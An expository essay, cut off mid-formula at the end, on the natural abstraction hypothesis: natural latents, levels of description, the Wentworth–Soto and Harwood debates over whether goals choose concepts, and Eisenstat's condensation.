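# Choosing a level of description when natural abstractions exist at many scales

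## What a natural abstraction is, and what "level" means

One forest has many true descriptions. A chemist can describe it as molecules, a botanist as living cells, and a forester as several thousand trees. A population biologist can describe it by its birth rates, death rates and spread of ages, and an ecologist as an ecosystem in which water, carbon and nitrogen move between plants, soil, fungi and animals. Each description leaves out nearly everything that the others keep. No mind can hold the forest in full detail, so any creature or machine that thinks about forests has to use a summary, and something has to determine which one.

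Perhaps the world determines which level of description to use, because certain summaries of a forest work well for any observer, whatever their goals. Or perhaps the choice depends on those goals. A timber merchant counts trunks, a plant pathologist looks at cells, and neither has much reason to adopt the other's description.

The view that the world does the settling has its most developed form in the natural abstraction hypothesis. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend), set it out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. A natural abstraction is a low-dimensional summary of part of the world that keeps what matters elsewhere, and Wentworth expects many kinds of mind to converge on the same ones. He splits the hypothesis into three claims:

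- Abstractability: most physical systems affect distant things only through a summary that has far fewer dimensions than the system has.
- Human-compatibility: those summaries are the concepts that people already use in ordinary thought and speech.
- Convergence: minds of many different designs learn roughly the same summaries.

"Distant" can mean distant in space or in time. A gear consists of a huge number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox takes only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. Wentworth's broader evidence for abstractability is that science works. A sled's speed might depend on billions of things, including the phase of the moon, yet an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them gets the same speed each time.

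A reader's summary posted under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* also describes a small computational test by Wentworth. He built a random network of noisy linear relations, picked two far-apart regions of 110 variables each, and measured the connection between them. It had between 3 and 10 dimensions, depending on how one counts. This is decent evidence for abstractability in one artificial setting, but it has no bearing on human-compatibility, since nobody has concepts for the parts of a random network.

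Some of the three claims can be true without the others, which is why the question about the forest arises. Another reader of the essay distinguished a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a stronger "unique abstraction hypothesis". The sled example supports the useful abstraction hypothesis, that good summaries exist. It gives no reason to think that each system has only one good summary, and the forest seems to have at least five.

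### Gas in a box

The standard example of a natural abstraction is a gas. A simple model of one is a sealed box full of balls that bounce off one another and off the walls without losing energy. An observer measures every position and velocity very precisely, though not perfectly. Each collision magnifies the small error, because a slight difference in the angle of impact becomes a larger difference in where the ball goes next. After enough collisions, the original measurements are almost useless for predicting where any ball is.

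The total energy of the balls, the number of balls, and the volume of the box stay the same. Wentworth argues that chaos wipes out everything except what the dynamics conserve, so nearly all that anyone can predict about a much later state comes from these three numbers. They are also, up to a change of units and some algebra, the quantities in the ideal gas law.

Greater intelligence does not help much here. *Maybe Insensitive Functions Are a Natural Ontology Generator* argues that if the bouncing-ball model is right, even a superintelligence would track the energy and other conserved quantities, then spread its probabilities as evenly as those quantities allow, just as a human physicist does. Any other large-scale prediction requires ever more precise starting measurements, and a real observer's precision is limited.

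The argument covers the long run, after the box has settled down. A commenter on Wentworth's essay noted that even after adopting the gas law, one could probably predict a little more by checking for wind currents in the box. An observer could go further and record a temperature for each cubic centimetre. Deciding how finely to measure is a choice of level, even in an example this favourable to natural abstractions. There is a separate dispute about what happens if an agent cares about the position of one particular particle.

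### Natural latents and the translation theorem

The gas example suggests a more general pattern, which *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) formalizes mathematically. A latent variable is a quantity in a model that we infer from observations instead of observing directly. If a die has an unknown bias, the rolls are observations and the bias is a latent variable.

Take two observable things, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ. Wentworth and Lorell define two conditions. The first is mediation, which holds when X₁ and X₂ are independent of each other given Λ:

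P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ]

Λ accounts for all the dependence between the two. Once an observer knows the die's bias, the first five hundred rolls don't help predict the next five hundred.

The other condition is redundancy. It holds when either observable is enough, alone, to recover the latent:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Real cases satisfy this only roughly, so the approximate version allows a small leftover uncertainty, H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for each i, where H is the number of bits still unknown about Λ once Xᵢ is known. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant in this sense, since almost any small patch of the bicycle's frame reveals it. A weaker version for many variables requires only that the latent be recoverable from all but one of them.

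A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a natural latent over two well-separated chunks of the gas, X₁ and X₂. An observer can measure the same temperature from either chunk, and once they know it, the exact motions in one chunk give no information about those in the other.

Natural latents do not always exist. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only when some deterministic relation links the variables and the variables are otherwise independent.

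Their main theorem is about when one agent's concepts can be translated into another's. Two agents can make identical predictions about the world while using quite different concepts, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the predictive distribution, meaning they assign the same probabilities to everything X₁ and X₂ might do, and each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent Bob uses, exactly when hers is a natural latent. Anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could then work out the value of hers.

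If Alice's latent is natural, she can compute it from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, so it is information that X₁ and X₂ share. Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, so all the information they share must pass through it, and it therefore determines Alice's latent. Conversely, if Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's, the guarantee must hold when he uses X₁ itself, which trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂, and when he uses X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

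The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of flipping a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then 1,000 times more, and taking the median result of each batch. The two medians nearly always agree, so an observer who knows one batch has, on average, about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other batch's median. The theorem then guarantees that an observer who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

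If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural over the same variables, each is a function of the other. They contain the same information in different notation, like a temperature given in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

This result concerns when concepts can match, and it is narrower than the convergence claim. It covers agents who already make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about other things. A child and a forester who look at the same trees do not meet that condition. The proof also does not show that minds will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect that they will. A system with limited bandwidth will tend to keep the smallest sufficient summary, and a system with unreliable inputs will tend to track what many inputs agree on. They add that convergence was not the paper's main question. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review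 of Wentworth's research programme, also uses separate names for the hypothesis that minds converge and the mathematical account of what they converge on. Minds could converge even if the mathematics of redundancy turned out to be the wrong description of their concepts.

### Levels

The level, or granularity, of a description is how much detail it keeps. More precisely, a description sorts a system's possible detailed states into groups, with two states in the same group when the description does not distinguish them. This sorting is called a partition. *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) defines one partition as finer than a second if each group of the first lies wholly inside some group of the second. The second is then a coarse-graining of the first.

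Temperature and pressure are the textbook example of a natural abstraction. A physicist who reports only those two numbers groups together an enormous number of molecular arrangements. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI systems, stresses that this grouping describes the same system at lower resolution and is not a different kind of description.

Another way to say this, which connects it to latents, is that one description is coarser than or equal to another exactly when it is a function of the other. Philosophers call a closely related idea supervenience, which means that nothing can differ at the higher level unless something differs at the lower. List (2017), in *Levels*, uses relations of supervenience or inclusion to put levels in a partial order, because some pairs of descriptions have no order between them.

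The translation theorem is therefore about levels, because when Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, hers is coarser or the two are equal. Wentworth and Lorell's results also imply that a natural latent is both the coarsest latent that mediates and the finest that is redundant. Removing anything from it leaves X₁ and X₂ dependent given what remains, and adding anything to it means that at least one of them no longer reveals the whole latent. So if a natural latent exists, the choice of X₁ and X₂ determines its level.

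The word "level" has other uses, though, and the five descriptions of the forest mix them.

A part-whole hierarchy orders things by composition, so cells make up a tree and trees make up a forest. Philosophers of science often have this in mind when they put physics below chemistry, chemistry below biology and biology below ecology. Elgin (2020), in *Concerning the Levels of the Empirical Sciences*, builds an account of the sciences' levels on the relation between a thing and its proper parts. Going up this hierarchy changes what is being described, from a cell to a tree, but does not always lose detail, since one could describe a single cell crudely and a whole forest down to the last leaf. List (2022), in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, accordingly treats composition and supervenience as different relations between levels. Learning about the parts also need not change the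 concept of the whole. Wentworth remarks that when people first saw under a microscope that wood consists of cells, they did not conclude that the things they had been calling trees were something else.

A kind hierarchy orders categories by generality, as in Dalmatian, dog, animal. Each step up merges narrower categories into a broader one, so it is a coarse-graining. Going from cell to tree is different because a cell is not a kind of tree. Wentworth accepts that people differ in how far down a kind hierarchy they go; some may have seventeen notions of snow where others have one.

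Two descriptions of the same thing are cross-cutting when neither refines the other. Species and age are cross-cutting ways to sort the trees in a forest, because oaks vary in age and trees of the same age can belong to different species. The population and ecosystem descriptions in the opening example are probably cross-cutting too. Two forests could have the same number of trees at every age but move very different amounts of water and carbon, or move the same amounts with different numbers of trees at each age. Formal models can also be cross-cutting. *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* treats a model of a string of bits as a set of strings, and its best models at different sizes are not, in general, nested.

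### Where the choice of level comes in

Wentworth and Lorell assume that their agents agree, or can come to agree, on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. They usually picture the two parts as separated in space or time, though the proof does not require this. The theorem takes the division as given, and a different division can have a different natural latent, or none.

Whether a latent is natural depends on which variables we choose. If the variables are two single rolls of a biased die, neither roll comes close to revealing the bias, so the bias is not redundant across them. If the variables are the first 500 rolls and the second 500, each set is enough to estimate the bias well, so the bias is a natural latent to a good approximation. For a gas, choosing two distant chunks at one moment gives temperature as the natural latent, while choosing the whole box at two distant moments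 gives whatever the dynamics conserve.

If X₁ and X₂ are two branches of one oak in the forest, each carries that tree's genome, and a natural latent over them should include it. If they are two large stands of oaks, the latent leaves out the peculiarities of any one tree and keeps what oaks have in common. Wentworth makes a similar point in reply to a comment on his essay. If the Earth were destroyed and a single tree survived, much of its DNA sequence would predict nothing far away, so it would not be a natural abstraction. The general pattern of tree DNA can be one because there are many genetically similar trees. If X₁ and X₂ are the same valley in two different centuries, the latent is more likely to include the soil and climate than anything about individual trees.

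Each of these latents may be natural over its own variables, and the theorem does not rank them. Wentworth and Lorell partly acknowledge this when they note that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world. Condensation, Sam Eisenstat's theory of how to organise information into latent variables, also starts from a given set of variables. So the merchant and the pathologist could agree on every prediction about the forest and both reason in natural latents, yet still use different concepts, because the merchant is comparing stands of timber and the pathologist is comparing patches of leaf.

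## The argument that goals choose the level, and the reply that the options are shared

The merchant and the pathologist compare different parts of the forest because they want different things from it. Several writers on natural abstractions have generalised from cases like this to the view that goals choose the level of description. They phrase the argument in different ways, but it needs four premises:

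1. The world supports valid natural abstractions at many levels.
2. Nothing in the world ranks one level above the rest.
3. A bounded agent, meaning one with limited memory and computing power, can use only some of these abstractions.
4. The agent's goals, senses and computing power determine which ones it uses.

If all of these are true, the level of a description depends on who is using it, and two capable agents may use different concepts without either making a mistake.

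Wentworth and Lorell's mathematics supports the premise that there are many levels, since choosing a new X₁ and X₂ can give a new natural latent. Hardly anyone disputes that agents are bounded, and Wentworth says he can't track every object in the world. The premise that nothing ranks the levels is harder to establish, because it requires ruling out every possible ranking. The translation theorem doesn't provide a ranking, but someone might still find one, such as a measure that favours latents covering larger regions of space and time.

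The last premise lumps together goals, senses and computing power. An owl and a bat hunting in the same wood have similar goals and very different senses, so if they represent the wood differently, that does not show that goals matter. To show that, one has to hold senses and computing power fixed, vary only the goal, and check whether the useful summary changes.

### The agent that cares about one particle

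The alignment researcher Martín Soto applied this argument to the gas in a box, in a conversation with Wentworth that he published in February 2024. Soto suggested that people find pressure useful because they are large-scale patterns themselves and so care about large-scale patterns. An agent that cared only about the exact position of one particle would have no use for pressure.

Wentworth disagreed. Suppose X is everything that an observer measures about the gas now, Y is the complete state of the gas much later, and s(X) is the pressure, volume and temperature. Because chaos wipes out the other information in X,

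P[Y | X] ≈ P[Y | s(X)]

The later position of one particle is part of Y, so if s(X) is enough for predicting all of Y, it is enough for predicting that position too. Despite its strange goal, the agent can't predict the position better than a physicist who knows the three usual numbers.

He allowed one exception. If the agent cares about, say, the tenth binary digit of the particle's position, no measurement improves on a blind guess, so the smallest sufficient summary is empty and the agent needs no abstraction.

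Soto was not persuaded. He said that pressure and the position of a chosen particle sort the possible states of the gas in essentially unrelated ways. Knowing the pressure does not tell the agent where the particle is, so the agent gains nothing by tracking pressure.

The argument and the reply both have a point, because a summary can be sufficient without being useful. When no measurement helps with a prediction, pressure is sufficient for it, but so is any other summary, including an empty one. The volume is the only part of the usual summary that helps predict where a single particle is in a gas at equilibrium, since the particle must be somewhere inside the box. An agent with this goal could therefore forget the temperature without predicting any worse, so the goal does change which summary is worth keeping, in this case to a coarser one.

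Wentworth replied that agents don't choose which features of the gas to track, because their observations fix what they can distinguish. Any real measurement has limited precision, and that limit, together with chaos, reduces the useful information to pressure, volume and temperature. The agent can only choose whether to discard some of that too.

In the gas, observation and chaos set the finest level useful for long-run prediction, and goals can only move an agent to a coarser one. This limits the argument that goals choose the level. How much it limits the argument in other systems depends on how many useful coarser levels they have, and a gas has unusually few.

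Soto then restated the position, and Wentworth agreed. Each observer has a limited collection of features that its senses let it track, and it chooses which of these to discard. Observers with different senses can track different features, so natural abstractions depend on the observer. They may also depend on goals, if an abstraction means a summary for one particular variable rather than for everything the observer can track. An agent cannot follow something its observations don't determine, even if it wants to. Soto thought evolved creatures would rarely have such goals, because a goal about something undetectable would never have benefited them.

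### Why Wentworth was not worried

Wentworth studies natural abstractions partly because he hopes people will be able to look inside an AI system, find its concepts, and redirect its planning towards a target they choose. Soto asked why this hope was not threatened if concepts depend on goals. During training, a system might acquire a goal about some molecular pattern, and its concepts might then change to track that pattern until inspectors no longer understood them. Inspectors could check repeatedly, but they might need a trillion checks if concepts were sensitive enough to goals.

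Wentworth replied that some goals reward general intelligence, for instance when an agent will learn only later what exactly it needs to achieve. Such an agent benefits from having many abstractions and being able to acquire new ones as needed. He thinks humans are like this. Each person isn't tracking countless natural abstractions, but he thinks people could pick up almost any of them, including the molecular pattern, by paying attention. He expects the same of any AI system capable enough to be both dangerous and very useful. Such a system would probably already have the most broadly relevant abstractions, including general facts about humans, though not necessarily facts about particular people.

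Soto gave the example of infrared light. Human eyes don't detect it, but people inferred that it existed, built thermal cameras, and now reason about it almost as if they could see it. Two agents that both keep extending what they can track in this way should end up able to track similar features, even if they started with different senses and goals. Soto expected their starting points to still make a small difference, and said he would like to see quantitative arguments for this. Wentworth agreed with this account, and neither estimated how large the difference would be.

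Afterwards, Soto still held that no statistical property of the world makes pressure useful to every possible observer, whatever it is trying to track, but he doubted that this philosophical point mattered much in practice. Observers that have learned enough, and have improved how they learn, might still agree on which concepts work best. He suggested redefining a natural abstraction as one that is a good summary on average, over most observers and goals. He admitted that the choice of average would be tricky and that the definition would not be much use if observers turned out to differ widely.

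### Why the gas is a misleading example

A commenter on the conversation thought the ideal gas example made Wentworth's case look too easy. The commenter argued that an ideal gas has identical particles and exactly one natural abstraction, with no useful levels between the two, so almost any goal leads to the same summary. But a realistic system may have a huge number of equally valid abstractions, which describe different observable things at many levels of detail, and a bounded agent will learn the tiny fraction that serves its goals.

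The claim about the gas is slightly too strong, since local temperatures are a useful intermediate level until the gas settles. The claim about realistic systems looks right, because chaos does not eliminate the forest's many levels as it eliminates the detailed motions of a gas. A tree that is diseased today will still be diseased next month, so the cellular description remains predictive, and so does the age structure of the whole population. Limits on observation rule out some descriptions of the forest, such as the exact position of every molecule, but not the pathologist's or the merchant's.

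The same commenter distinguished final goals from instrumental goals, such as gathering resources or information, which an agent pursues as a means to something else. Agents with very different final goals may share instrumental ones, which could lead them to share concepts. But a final goal can be almost anything, so an agent may need extra concepts just to represent it. The commenter's example was the concept of a kosher animal, which it is hard to imagine anyone forming without contact with Jewish law. An AI system that needed to predict observant Jews would learn the concept anyway, for instrumental reasons. The commenter was less confident that people could learn whatever concepts an AI system's final goals might require.

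On this view, two agents that could each learn any abstraction available in the environment will still learn different ones if they pursue different instrumental goals.

### Harwood's case against convergence

Soto thinks that convergence needs more argument, but Alfred Harwood goes further in *Abstractions are not Natural*. He thinks that when two systems do converge on the same concepts, it is almost entirely because the systems themselves are alike. He asks when two systems with different concepts would count as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, and for each plausible pair he finds, he imagines how a defender would explain away the difference.

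A defender of natural abstractions will attribute some differences in concepts to differences in sensors, environment or cognitive capacity. If two systems look at the same scene, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one, only the first acquires a concept of blue, and the defender will say this is because the cameras differ. The defender will say that an inhabitant of North Sentinel Island, which has almost no contact with the rest of the world, has no concept of a laptop because the islander's environment is different, and that a tarantula would not acquire a good concept of Bulgaria even if it were exposed to lectures on Bulgarian history, because its brain can't support one.

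The remaining possibility is that goals determine which concepts an agent uses. Mice presumably have a concept of the vibrations a cat makes when it approaches from behind, and honeybees respond to the dance another bee performs to indicate flowers about forty metres away. People don't form these concepts by default because they have no use for them. Harwood points out that these examples are flawed, since bees also have different senses and far smaller brains than people. He therefore sketches a simple game in which two programs are identical except for the pattern of black and white squares that earns them points, and he expects each program to divide the board in the way that helps it score.

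This is the controlled comparison that the argument about goals needs, though it is a thought experiment and Harwood did not train the programs. No square on the board affects any other, so only the scoring rule makes the top half a sensible unit. The forest is different, because a tree's cells share water, sugar and a genome whether or not anyone wants timber. Harwood's game shows convincingly that goals can supply divisions where the world has none, but it is weaker evidence about a world that already has its own.

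Harwood then considers four ways of repairing the hypothesis:

- Add conditions. Many systems will converge if they have similar senses, similar environments, similar constraints and similar goals. He worries that this ends up close to what he calls the Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis, on which systems converge if they are exactly alike.
- Claim only that some natural abstractions exist, and that his counterexamples happen not to be among them. He asks for an example that survives every change of senses, constraints and goals, and offers to design a system that lacks it.
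- Measure similarity. Harwood credits Alex Altair, a researcher in agent foundations, with the suggestion that small changes to a system's goals might change its abstractions only a little, and that a large change in its abstractions would require goals that were exponentially different.
- Separate what exists from what agents use. There might be an objectively best set of abstractions, just as general relativity might be objectively the right way to think about gravity, even though many intelligent agents never learn it.

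Commenters answered the request for examples with the counting numbers, being empty or full, and the concepts of an atom and of food. Harwood could probably describe a mind that lacked any one of these, but that would not refute much, because the hypothesis concerns a wide variety of minds, not every possible one. The suggestion about measuring similarity deals with that problem more directly, but Harwood knew of no work that had tried it.

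His last option is closest to Wentworth's reply, but Harwood says that someone would still have to prove that the objective set is also the most useful one in some practical sense, perhaps by showing that no agent can succeed at its goals without using it.

### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth went through Harwood's conditions in the comments under *Abstractions are not Natural*. He agreed that we should expect systems to converge only if they share most of their environment. He denied that they need similar senses. Convergence takes more capability when senses differ, but people still came to use the concepts of infrared, microwaves and radio waves. Another commenter added that deaf-blind people who learn to speak and understand speech by touch go on to use the same concepts as everyone else.

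Wentworth wrote that systems don't need similar goals or constraints to converge, and that a failure to converge across different goals and constraints is among the clearest things that would falsify his hypothesis. He added that the goals and constraints have to reward fairly general-purpose abilities, and that the system has to have actually acquired those abilities.

He then said he takes the hypothesis to be that any given environment has a specific, discrete set of abstractions that are natural for the agents in it. A fully general and capable agent must be able to use nearly all of them, though it may learn some only when it needs them. A weaker or narrower agent uses only some of them, and two weak agents are more likely to use the same ones if they have similar senses and goals. Even for weak agents, the hypothesis predicts that nobody will find concepts varying continuously from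 one agent to another, with every intermediate concept in use somewhere.

Harwood asked whether the universe makes it impossible to model the world without natural abstractions. Wentworth said it is possible but takes far more computation or data. A system could in principle get the right answers by simulating everything at the level of quantum physics, or by learning from exponentially more data. It could also use an abstraction that doesn't match the world, but then its predictions would be wrong. Reasoning that is both efficient and correct uses natural abstractions.

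People agree about cats and pain, but disagree about whether some colours are blue or green and about what freedom requires in a particular case. *Convergence of abstractions*, by the agent foundations research group Dovetail, asks when such differences are somebody's mistake and when they come from different goals. Wentworth's account gives a way to answer. On his account, if two agents have different concepts, then one of them is wrong, or one uses extra resources on detail that the other does without, or they have chosen different concepts from the same set. The third case is the only one in which goals explain the difference and both agents reason correctly and efficiently, as with the merchant and the pathologist.

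### What the reply gives up and what it keeps

According to the shared-set reply, the environment fixes which abstractions are available, and goals only select among them. This is consistent with most of the argument it answers. Wentworth grants that there are many natural abstractions, that bounded agents use some of them, and that goals and senses influence which ones. He did not rank the levels of a forest in what he wrote to Harwood. So he can accept that two capable agents may be using different concepts at a given moment.

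He keeps a limit on how different the concepts can be. If the reply is right, the merchant's concepts and the pathologist's belong to one set, each person could learn the other's, and neither has a slightly distorted version of the other's concepts that would make them misunderstand each other. This last point depends on the set being discrete. If the available abstractions varied continuously, nearly any way of dividing the forest would be in the set, and we would learn almost nothing about two agents from knowing that they chose from it.

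The reply also changes the meaning of "convergence". Harwood quotes Wentworth's earlier statement that a wide variety of cognitive architectures "will learn to use approximately the same" high-level concepts, which is a claim about the concepts minds actually have. In the comments, Wentworth defends a claim about the concepts that sufficiently general minds are able to have. The difference explains a frustration Harwood expresses in the same discussion. When he says that many systems don't share abstractions, people tend to agree that this is obvious but don't treat it as evidence against the hypothesis. It is evidence against the claim about the concepts minds actually have, but not against the claim about the concepts they could have.

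The larger the shared set of options is, the less reassuring it is. Suppose the environment offers a million natural abstractions and two agents each use a thousand, picked at random. On average they would have one in common. If the environment offers only two thousand, they would have five hundred in common. The commenter who thought that realistic systems have a huge number of valid abstractions is in effect claiming that people are closer to the first case. Wentworth's best answer is that agents don't pick at random. Some abstractions are relevant to nearly everything in an environment, and any capable agent will have those, so the overlap will be largest among the most important ones. This seems plausible for ideas like solid object, distance or living thing, but it's less obvious for the choice between trees and tree populations, both of which are relevant to many things.

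The proviso about general abilities could also protect the hypothesis from any contrary evidence. If someone finds a system whose concepts are not natural ones, a defender can say that the system isn't general enough. The hypothesis stays testable only if people can judge generality without checking a system's concepts, for example by measuring how well the system performs on tasks it did not encounter in training.

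### Recognising someone else's abstraction

Even if every agent could form every abstraction in the set, an agent might not be able to work out which one another agent is using. The commenter on Soto's conversation accused Wentworth of conflating these two abilities. Forming an abstraction means going from regularities in the data to a concept, while understanding another agent's abstraction means going from that agent's concept to the regularities it predicts. A person forming a concept has a purpose that directs their attention to certain observations and ways of summarising them. Someone interpreting the concept doesn't know that purpose, and there are a vast number of possibilities.

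This is a problem for Wentworth's remark that he could understand an AI system's concept of some molecular pattern once he paid attention to it. Paying attention to the right pattern is easy only for someone who already knows which pattern it is. The commenter thought the problem would be serious for the plan to redirect an AI system's planning, because people would have to identify the system's original target before they could safely replace it.

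The way people learn words gives Wentworth's side a good reply. Someone who already has the concept of snow can usually learn what "snow" means from a handful of examples, although those examples are logically consistent with an astronomical number of meanings. Learners could not do this by searching through every possible meaning, but they could if they considered only a short list of natural ones. Defenders can also point to animals. If other minds used concepts that outsiders couldn't recognise, people would often see octopuses do things that worked without being able to explain how. Instead, people can generally work out what an animal is responding to and why its behaviour succeeds.

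Agents that share an environment are also part of each other's environment. One commenter on Harwood's essay argued that if two programs with different scoring rules played on the same board, each would have to learn the other's way of dividing the board so that it could predict the other's moves. Likewise, a sawmill owner who buys from many merchants will learn to think in their grades of timber, whatever the owner's own interests are.

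These answers are strongest where the two parties are already alike. People who teach each other words share a body plan, senses and most of their everyday goals, which could narrow the candidate meanings even if the structure of the world did not. Honeybees are a better test because they share much less with people. People did work out what the bees' dance meant, but as Harwood stresses, it took years of study by researchers who specifically wanted to know. So a shared set of options seems to make it possible to recognise another agent's abstraction, while the time it takes depends on how similar the agents are and how much of the other's behaviour one can observe.

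### Concepts that need other concepts first

The same commenter raised a second difficulty: many abstractions are built out of others. To understand a new concept, an agent must first understand the concepts that define it, then the concepts that define those, until it reaches ones it already has. A bounded agent may not be able to learn all of them, even if each is a natural abstraction. If that is right, there are natural abstractions that an agent can't pick up when it needs them, and Wentworth's claim about human general intelligence is too strong. Harwood's example of general relativity illustrates the same difficulty. A brilliant physicist who wanted to understand gravity could not have arrived at the theory quickly before the necessary mathematics existed.

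A partial answer is that people often form a high-level concept before they have any of the lower-level ones. A reply under Soto's conversation gives the genome of a tree species as an example. Long before anyone could read DNA, people could infer that something carried the information that makes trees of one species so similar and able to interbreed. They knew that the latent existed, but not its value or what it was made of. Scientists identified DNA as the carrier most of a century before anyone knew the sequence.

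The example shows that an agent can refer to something, and reason about it usefully, without having built up the levels beneath it. It also shows that building those levels can take decades, during which anyone who needed the sequence itself had to do without it. Whether a shared set of options helps an agent therefore depends on what the agent needs to do with the concept. If it only needs to talk about the concept or make rough predictions, it may be able to skip most of the levels.

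The difficulty is smaller than it looks for the levels of the forest, because concepts need not build on one another in the order that parts make up wholes. People had the concept of a tree long before they knew about cells, so the forester can describe the population or the individual tree without knowing biochemistry. The ecologist's description requires more knowledge, because following nitrogen through a forest takes some concept of nitrogen, which comes from chemistry. An agent with little capacity for chemistry could share all the ecologist's abstractions about trunks and stands and still be unable to reach the ecosystem description.

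### Useful for what?

Soto's deepest objection, which he develops in *Why does generalization work*, concerns what makes an abstraction natural. He argues that the positions and velocities of particles alone cannot show that pressure is important. Someone might call pressure natural to track because it is easy to calculate from temperature, or because it affects whether a person can survive in a room, but both reasons start from another large-scale variable that the speaker already tracks or cares about.

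Soto offers an explanation of why it seems important anyway. A person is a large-scale pattern, and large-scale patterns share information with one another. Pressure can kill a person for the same reason that a person can easily detect it. The position of a single electron is hard to detect, so it almost never makes the difference between life and death. People therefore find the world conveniently regular, because the regularities that matter to them are the ones they can see. Soto wonders whether a universe that looked like noise to us might contain other patterns, complex enough to track one another, to which ours would look just as noisy.

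One could reply that pressure is useful for a great many purposes, not only human ones. Soto thinks this fails because any variable helps predict as many others as we care to construct. The position of one particle, for example, helps predict whether that particle is in the left half of the box, whether it is there while the gas is warm, whether it is there while the gas is cold, and so on. If all of these count equally, every variable is useful for countless things. To claim that pressure is useful for more things that matter, we have to say which things matter.

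A commenter on Soto's conversation objected that people often make too much of the fact that descriptions may depend on observers, since it doesn't follow that any description will fit the world. The commenter borrowed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of the centre point of America, with half of the population on each side, which anyone can define but which little else depends on. Pressure, by contrast, pushes pistons and bursts pipes, and the commenter suspected that nearly any mind that tried to model the world would end up with the concept. Soto answered that this argument runs into the same circularity, because measuring how much a variable affects requires choosing which effects to count.

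Wentworth and Lorell's definition gives a better answer than either, because it does not mention usefulness. It concerns the information that two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, share. That information doesn't depend on how anyone groups or labels the possible states of each part. If someone arbitrarily relabeled every arrangement of molecules in one chunk of gas, the two chunks would still have their temperature in common, though it might be harder to spot. So we can derive a large-scale variable from microscopic states, given a division into parts and a probability distribution over what the parts do.

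Some of the circularity remains, because the definition takes the division into parts as given. Wentworth's usual answer is that physics supplies the division. Things interact with their neighbours, so regions far apart in space or time are a natural choice of parts for any agent in the same universe, whatever it wants. Soto tests this with a case in which someone scrambles the spatial positions in a computer simulation of our universe. An observer of the scrambled version would find it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to detect molecules or even notice that interactions are local. A defender can reply that a fixed scrambling doesn't change which parts influence which others, so a patient enough observer could in principle reconstruct the neighbourhoods. Soto does not claim that anything in our own universe lives in a scrambled version of it. In a comment under *Why does generalization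 work*, he calls his point trivial at heart, though possibly useful for clearing up confusion.

If locality settles what may count as a part, then it rules out Soto's stranger possibilities, and agents in our universe can't invent their abstractions from nothing. But locality helps much less in choosing between the forest's levels. Two patches of one leaf are separate regions, and so are two stands of oak a mile apart. Physics permits both divisions and many others, and an agent that can't attend to all of them at once has to choose for some other reason.

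## Nested levels as a hierarchy of latent variables

An agent may not have to choose between describing a forest as leaf patches or as stands of oak, because it could keep several levels of description at once, as long as it knows which information belongs to which level. An invented forest, small enough that we can count every bit of information, shows how this could work and why one natural latent is not enough.

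The forest fills two valleys, and each valley has two stands. A forester picks three trees in every stand and fills in a 12-bit card for each tree. Four bits describe the valley's climate and are shared by all six trees in the valley. Three bits describe the stand's soil and are shared by the three trees in that stand. The last five bits describe only the tree itself. Climate, soil and individual traits are as random as fair coin flips and independent of one another. In general terms, each valley is a group, each stand is a cluster within a group, and each card is an observation.

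### How the choice of variables fixes the level

Suppose the variables are the three cards from one stand. Their natural latent is the seven bits of climate and soil. Each card reveals all seven, and once an observer knows them, the cards have nothing else in common. The four climate bits alone are not enough, because the cards would still share the three soil bits. The latent also can't include one tree's individual traits, because the other two cards don't reveal them.

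If the variables are two cards, one from each of the two stands in a valley, the natural latent is the four climate bits. It can't include the soil of either stand, because the other stand's card doesn't reveal it. Two cards from different valleys share no information, so their natural latent is empty.

If the variables are all six cards from one valley, there is no natural latent. Anything that every card reveals must be common to both stands, which share only their climate, so the latent can hold at most the four climate bits. But given the climate, cards from the same stand still share three bits of soil, so mediation fails.

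The weaker redundancy condition avoids this problem because it requires only that the cards still reveal the latent when any one of them is left out. The ten bits that describe the climate and both soils satisfy it, since any five of the cards include at least one from each stand. However, a single ten-bit latent does not show that four of its bits belong to the valley and three to each stand. The forester could instead treat each stand's three cards as one large variable. The natural latent over the two stands is then the four climate bits again, without the soil bits.

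### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, gives each level its own latent variable. *Condensation*, an essay from the same year by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, introduces the theory by describing an information desk. Guests bring questions from a known list and often ask several at once. The clerks have a set of notebooks, each labeled with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk fetches every notebook labeled with any of the guest's questions. The aim is to divide the information among the notebooks so that clerks fetch as little text as possible.

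For example, questions about fluid mechanics and population dynamics both require differential equations. If each subject's notebook covers differential equations, a guest who asks about both subjects gets the same material twice. Putting both subjects in one notebook would avoid the repetition, but a guest who asked only about populations would get fluid mechanics too. The best arrangement has a separate notebook on differential equations, labeled with both subjects.

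Compression instead aims to make the whole file as short as possible, but a reader usually has to unpack all of it to look up one fact.

In the mathematical version, the questions become the given variables, and the notebooks become latent variables. Each latent Λ(S) has a label S, the set of given variables it serves. Most possible labels have empty latents. The latents whose labels include a given variable must together determine it exactly.

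The conditioned score measures how much an agent must read to answer questions about a set A of given variables:

score(A) = the sum, over every label S that overlaps A, of H(Λ(S) | all latents whose labels strictly contain S)

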